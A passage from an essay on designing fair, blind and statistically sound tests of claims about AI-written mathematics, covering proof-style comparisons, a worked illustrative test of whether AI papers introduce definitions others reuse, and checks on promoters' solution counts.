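| Available materials | Proofs, code and logs, with version numbers | Nobody can recount the score |
| Human contribution | Who chose the problem, picked between approaches and corrected mistakes | Each side gives all the credit to the party it prefers |
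| Originality, significance and outside review | How judges searched earlier work, and who assessed the result | A correct proof passes for a new or important one |

### Could people pass the same test?

A test can look demanding and still reveal little about AI. *From Solvers to Research* and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discuss the "AlphaZero Test", which the number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed this year. It is named after a chess program that taught itself from the rules alone. Sarnak would give a theorem prover a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan in its original form, with no outside data or theory, and ask whether the conjecture is true.

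Ramanujan's 1916 conjecture is easy to state. If you multiply out the infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…, the number in front of qᵖ, where p is prime, is never larger than 2p^(11/2) in absolute value. For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s, using theories that mathematicians had spent decades building.

Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail on the conjecture and on most theorems whose proofs now depend on a large body of theory. He has said in advance what would surprise him, and a success would be astonishing. But a failure would hardly distinguish AI from people, since no person has proved the conjecture without that theory either. The test also needs a time limit, because a prover that has not yet succeeded may still do so.

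A fairer version would use several theorems that once required a new theory, and a model trained only on what mathematicians had published before that theory existed. The model would start roughly where people started, so we could compare its progress with theirs, including how many people failed and how long the successful ones took.

### Judging proofs without knowing who wrote them

People compared human and machine proofs blind long before the current models existed. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) described a program that solved simple university exercises, such as proving that the intersection of two open sets is open, and wrote its answers in ordinary English. Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write proofs for five of the same exercises, without telling them why.

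Gowers then posted all fifteen proofs on his blog in random order, without mentioning a computer, and asked readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. To keep the answers independent, he held back all the comments until the experiment was over. Readers criticised the program's writing heavily and preferred the human versions for most of the exercises, but they took its proofs for the work of a person who wrote awkwardly, and nobody suspected that a program was involved.

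Next, Ganesalingam and Gowers told readers about the program and asked them to identify its proofs. Every exercise drew at least 300 votes, and one drew more than 1,000. About half the voters were right, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three proofs. Nearly half of them said they were certain, but a surprising number of people were certain about a wrong answer.

Many readers had noticed that for each exercise exactly one proof ended with "we are done". The program always wrote the same text for a given proof, because Ganesalingam and Gowers did not want anyone to suspect them of running it repeatedly and choosing the best version. This also made the program's proofs easier to spot.

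Current models write far more fluently, but their proofs may still be recognisable as AI work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* reports an experiment in which models proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* again. For each proposition, the researchers compared the earlier results and definitions that different proofs cited. On a scale from 0 (no citations in common) to 1 (identical citations), two runs of the same Claude model averaged about 0.68, while a Claude proof and Euclid's own averaged about 0.37. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Euclid's were the only human proofs in the comparison, and a modern mathematician's might differ from them just as much. Even so, a judge who had seen a few of the AI proofs could probably learn to recognise others.

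Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, told Harvard FAS that referees had noticed an unusual "texture" in some answers, with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest ones. First Proof hid which AI system had written each answer, but the referees knew they were grading only AI. A separate referee had already checked the human solutions. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the same experts would have been kinder to a human proof with the same faults.

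One remedy is to have an editor who isn't a judge put every proof into a common format, with the same headings, notation and level of detail. This would work for judging whether the ideas are original, but it would spoil a test of readability by removing differences in the writing. It is better to test readability by measuring what readers can do after reading a proof, which depends less on their opinion of the author.

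### A worked test of "AI does not build theory"

The following test is illustrative. Nobody has run it, and all the results are invented.

A single good example would refute "AI does not build theory" if the claim were taken literally, but critics usually mean something less absolute. Suppose a critic agrees to defend the claim that other mathematicians use new definitions from AI papers less than half as often as those from human papers. Definitions are only a small part of a theory, but every theory needs some, and we can observe whether mathematicians use them.

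The two sides draw 200 AI-written papers and 200 human papers at random from lists they have agreed on. All the papers appeared in the same three months, and each solves or advances a problem that somebody had already posed. The lists match in field and contain only one paper per problem, because OpenAI's October release had about two for each. Each human paper is the first public draft, since it would be unfair to compare raw AI manuscripts with papers that journal referees had already improved.

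A paper passes if, within 18 months, independent authors use one of its new definitions in a proof of their own. A mention in the introduction is not enough, and a paper with no new definition fails. Independent authors share no co-author, employer or funding with the original team. At least one person must be able to explain the later proof, so that a paper can't pass just because AI models cite one another. Judges see the definition and the passage that uses it, with all names removed.

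Both sides also agree in advance how to read the numbers. If the human and AI pass rates are h and a, the margin of error for the gap between them is

1.96 × √( h(1 − h)/200 + a(1 − a)/200 ).

The claim passes this test if the gap is larger than the margin and loses its support otherwise.

| Human papers that pass | AI papers that pass | Gap | Agreed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 (15%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 11 points, give or take about 6 | The claim survives |
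| 30 of 200 (15%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 2 points, give or take about 7 | The claim loses its support |

If 8 AI papers pass, the true gap is probably between 5 and 17 points in favour of human papers, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But those eight papers would still refute the claim that AI never produces a definition that other people use. If 26 pass, the true gap could be anywhere from 9 points in favour of human papers to 5 points in favour of AI. The critic would then have no evidence of a difference, though the test would not have proved that there is none.

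This is a severe test in Mayo's sense, because if AI papers were as good as human ones by this measure, the claim would pass only about one time in 40. The test is much worse at detecting small differences. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, it would find the gap only about a third of the time, and raising that to 80% would take around 700 papers in each group.

The test needs the human papers for comparison. If 8 AI papers passed, a critic could truthfully say that 96% of AI papers contained no definition that anyone else used, but the same would be true of 85% of the human papers. A single AI paper's failure would have a likelihood ratio of 96/85, or about 1.1, so it would be almost no evidence of a weakness specific to AI. Only the difference between the two rates would be evidence about AI in particular.

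A stricter standard makes the problem worse. Suppose one human paper in a thousand starts a new branch of mathematics. If AI papers did so at the same rate, a sample of 200 would have about an 82% chance of containing none. A critic who demanded a new branch and looked only at AI papers would therefore probably report a failure even if AI papers were as good as human ones.

Finally, both sides write down what they will believe after each possible result. Suppose they agree that the claim has a 90% chance of surviving the test if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The 20% allows for a real difference that is smaller than the critic says. The critic starts out 80% confident in the claim and the promoter 20%.

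| | Confidence before | If the claim survives | If it loses its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 80% | 95% | 33% |
| Promoter | 20% | 53% | 3% |

If the claim survives, the promoter has to admit that it is slightly more likely to be true than false.

A follow-up test could get closer to what people mean by theory. *From Solvers to Research* suggests asking whether a new definition simplifies previously separate tasks that nobody used to create or score the definition. Specialists could ask this question about every definition that passed, from both groups, without knowing where each came from.

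### Shorter tests

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) tried to measure whether AI mathematics is unreadable. In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, they paired 135 of OpenAI's October papers with human papers from top journals in the same fields, and cut the two papers in each pair to the same length. They then looked for gaps, where a text has linked words in pairs but has not yet used them all in one sentence. For example, one sentence might connect "odd" with "square", another "square" with "remainder", and a third "odd" with "remainder". The gap closes when a single sentence uses all three words.

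Kapulkin and Kershaw added up how long such gaps stayed open and divided the total by the result for randomly shuffled words. The human paper had the lower score in 126 of the 135 pairs, with typical scores of 0.58 for human papers and 0.72 for AI papers. But they acknowledge that the difference could come from writing style rather than reasoning. The human papers had also gone through journal publication, which probably improved the writing.

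In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined formal proofs instead. A proof can be much shorter if it establishes a useful lemma once and reuses it rather than repeating the argument. By Aryal's measure, AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the available shortening, compared with 73% for the human proofs in Mathlib. Among proofs that did not call on automatic tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. This supports the complaint that AI proofs are longer than they need to be, but neither study measured whether anyone understood the mathematics.

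A direct test would give 100 graduate students a week with one paper each, half of them AI papers and half human papers of similar difficulty. Each student would then explain the proof at a blackboard and adapt it to a slightly different problem, and a specialist would judge whether they succeeded without knowing which kind of paper they had read. A critic who says that AI papers are unreadable might predict that 60% of the students will succeed with human papers and under 30% with AI papers. If the two groups did about equally well, the critic would have to give up the general claim, although a particular proof could still be unreadable.

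To test the charge that AI proofs are "unoriginal", both sides could choose 50 AI proofs and 50 human proofs at random. Independent specialists would first mark the step on which each proof depends, because an author's own account of the key idea could mislead the judges. Other specialists would then search earlier work for that step, spending the same number of hours on each proof, with all the proofs in a common format. If the critic is right, they will find a precedent much more often for the AI proofs. If they find one for 80% of the AI proofs and 75% of the human ones, most of the proofs in both groups recombine known ideas, and the charge is not specific to AI.

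Specialists need to judge a problem's importance before a machine solves it, so that nobody can mark it down after learning who solved it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent solutions to 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, but AI systems had ranked that list. A critic could reasonably ask for a human ranking. In January, specialists could score 500 open problems from 1 to 10. At the end of the year, anyone could compare the scores of the problems solved by AI, those solved by people, and those still open. If the problems AI solves are unimportant, as critics claim, their scores should be clearly lower than the rest.

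Promoters' claims need the same treatment. The website Left to Solve invites people to direct AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and by 1 December news coverage was repeating its count of 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on a blog critical of such claims, says that thousands of the accepted submissions need further review and that many addressed the wrong question. We can't determine from the site's total or the post's "many" how many of the original problems AI has solved.

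A random sample of 100 of the 2,616 would give a good estimate of how many survive scrutiny. The promoter first predicts how many in the sample will survive, perhaps 90. Experts then check whether each formal statement matches the original problem and whether someone had already solved it. If 60 survive, the true total is probably between about 1,300 and 1,800. That would contradict both the promoter's headline and any critic who had dismissed the whole collection as noise.

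Some promoters make vaguer claims. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. To test the prediction, someone has to replace "a few years" with a date, such as the end of 2029, and define "superhuman". It might mean that AI definitions pass the 18-month test clearly more often than definitions from leading mathematicians.

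### Where such tests can go wrong

An 18-month test misses good definitions that take decades to catch on. The human papers face the same deadline, which reduces the problem, but the test would still be unfair to AI if its definitions spread more slowly than human ones for reasons such as poor writing. The two sides could publish a result after 18 months and agree to count again after five years.

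A boycott is a more serious problem, because mathematicians who agree with *The AI dissenter viewpoint* may refuse to build on AI results. If 60% of the mathematicians who would otherwise have used an AI definition refused to, a true pass rate of 15% could fall to as little as 6%, and the critic's claim would survive because of the boycott. The organisers could ask people in each field beforehand whether they would use AI work. They could also show mathematicians some of the definitions anonymously and ask which ones they would use. Publicity can have the opposite effect, since people may study a weak idea because a famous company announced it.

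These tests also take a lot of experts' time. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, said one of the main findings of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Models will also change before a long test ends, and opinions can change quickly with them. *From Solvers to Research* gives the example of the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin. In an interview published in December 2025, he described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. An 18-month test of papers from October 2026 would end in April 2028, but its results would apply to the models of 2026.

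That is enough to judge a claim about those models. To cover newer models, organisers could start a new sample every six months and publish each result when it is ready. Before each round, critics would have to say whether they expected the gap to last, and promoters who expected the next model to close it would have to name the round when that would happen. Claims about proving alone can be tested much faster. First Proof plans its fourth round for the first half of January 2027, so anyone who wants to record a forecast for it has about a month to do so.
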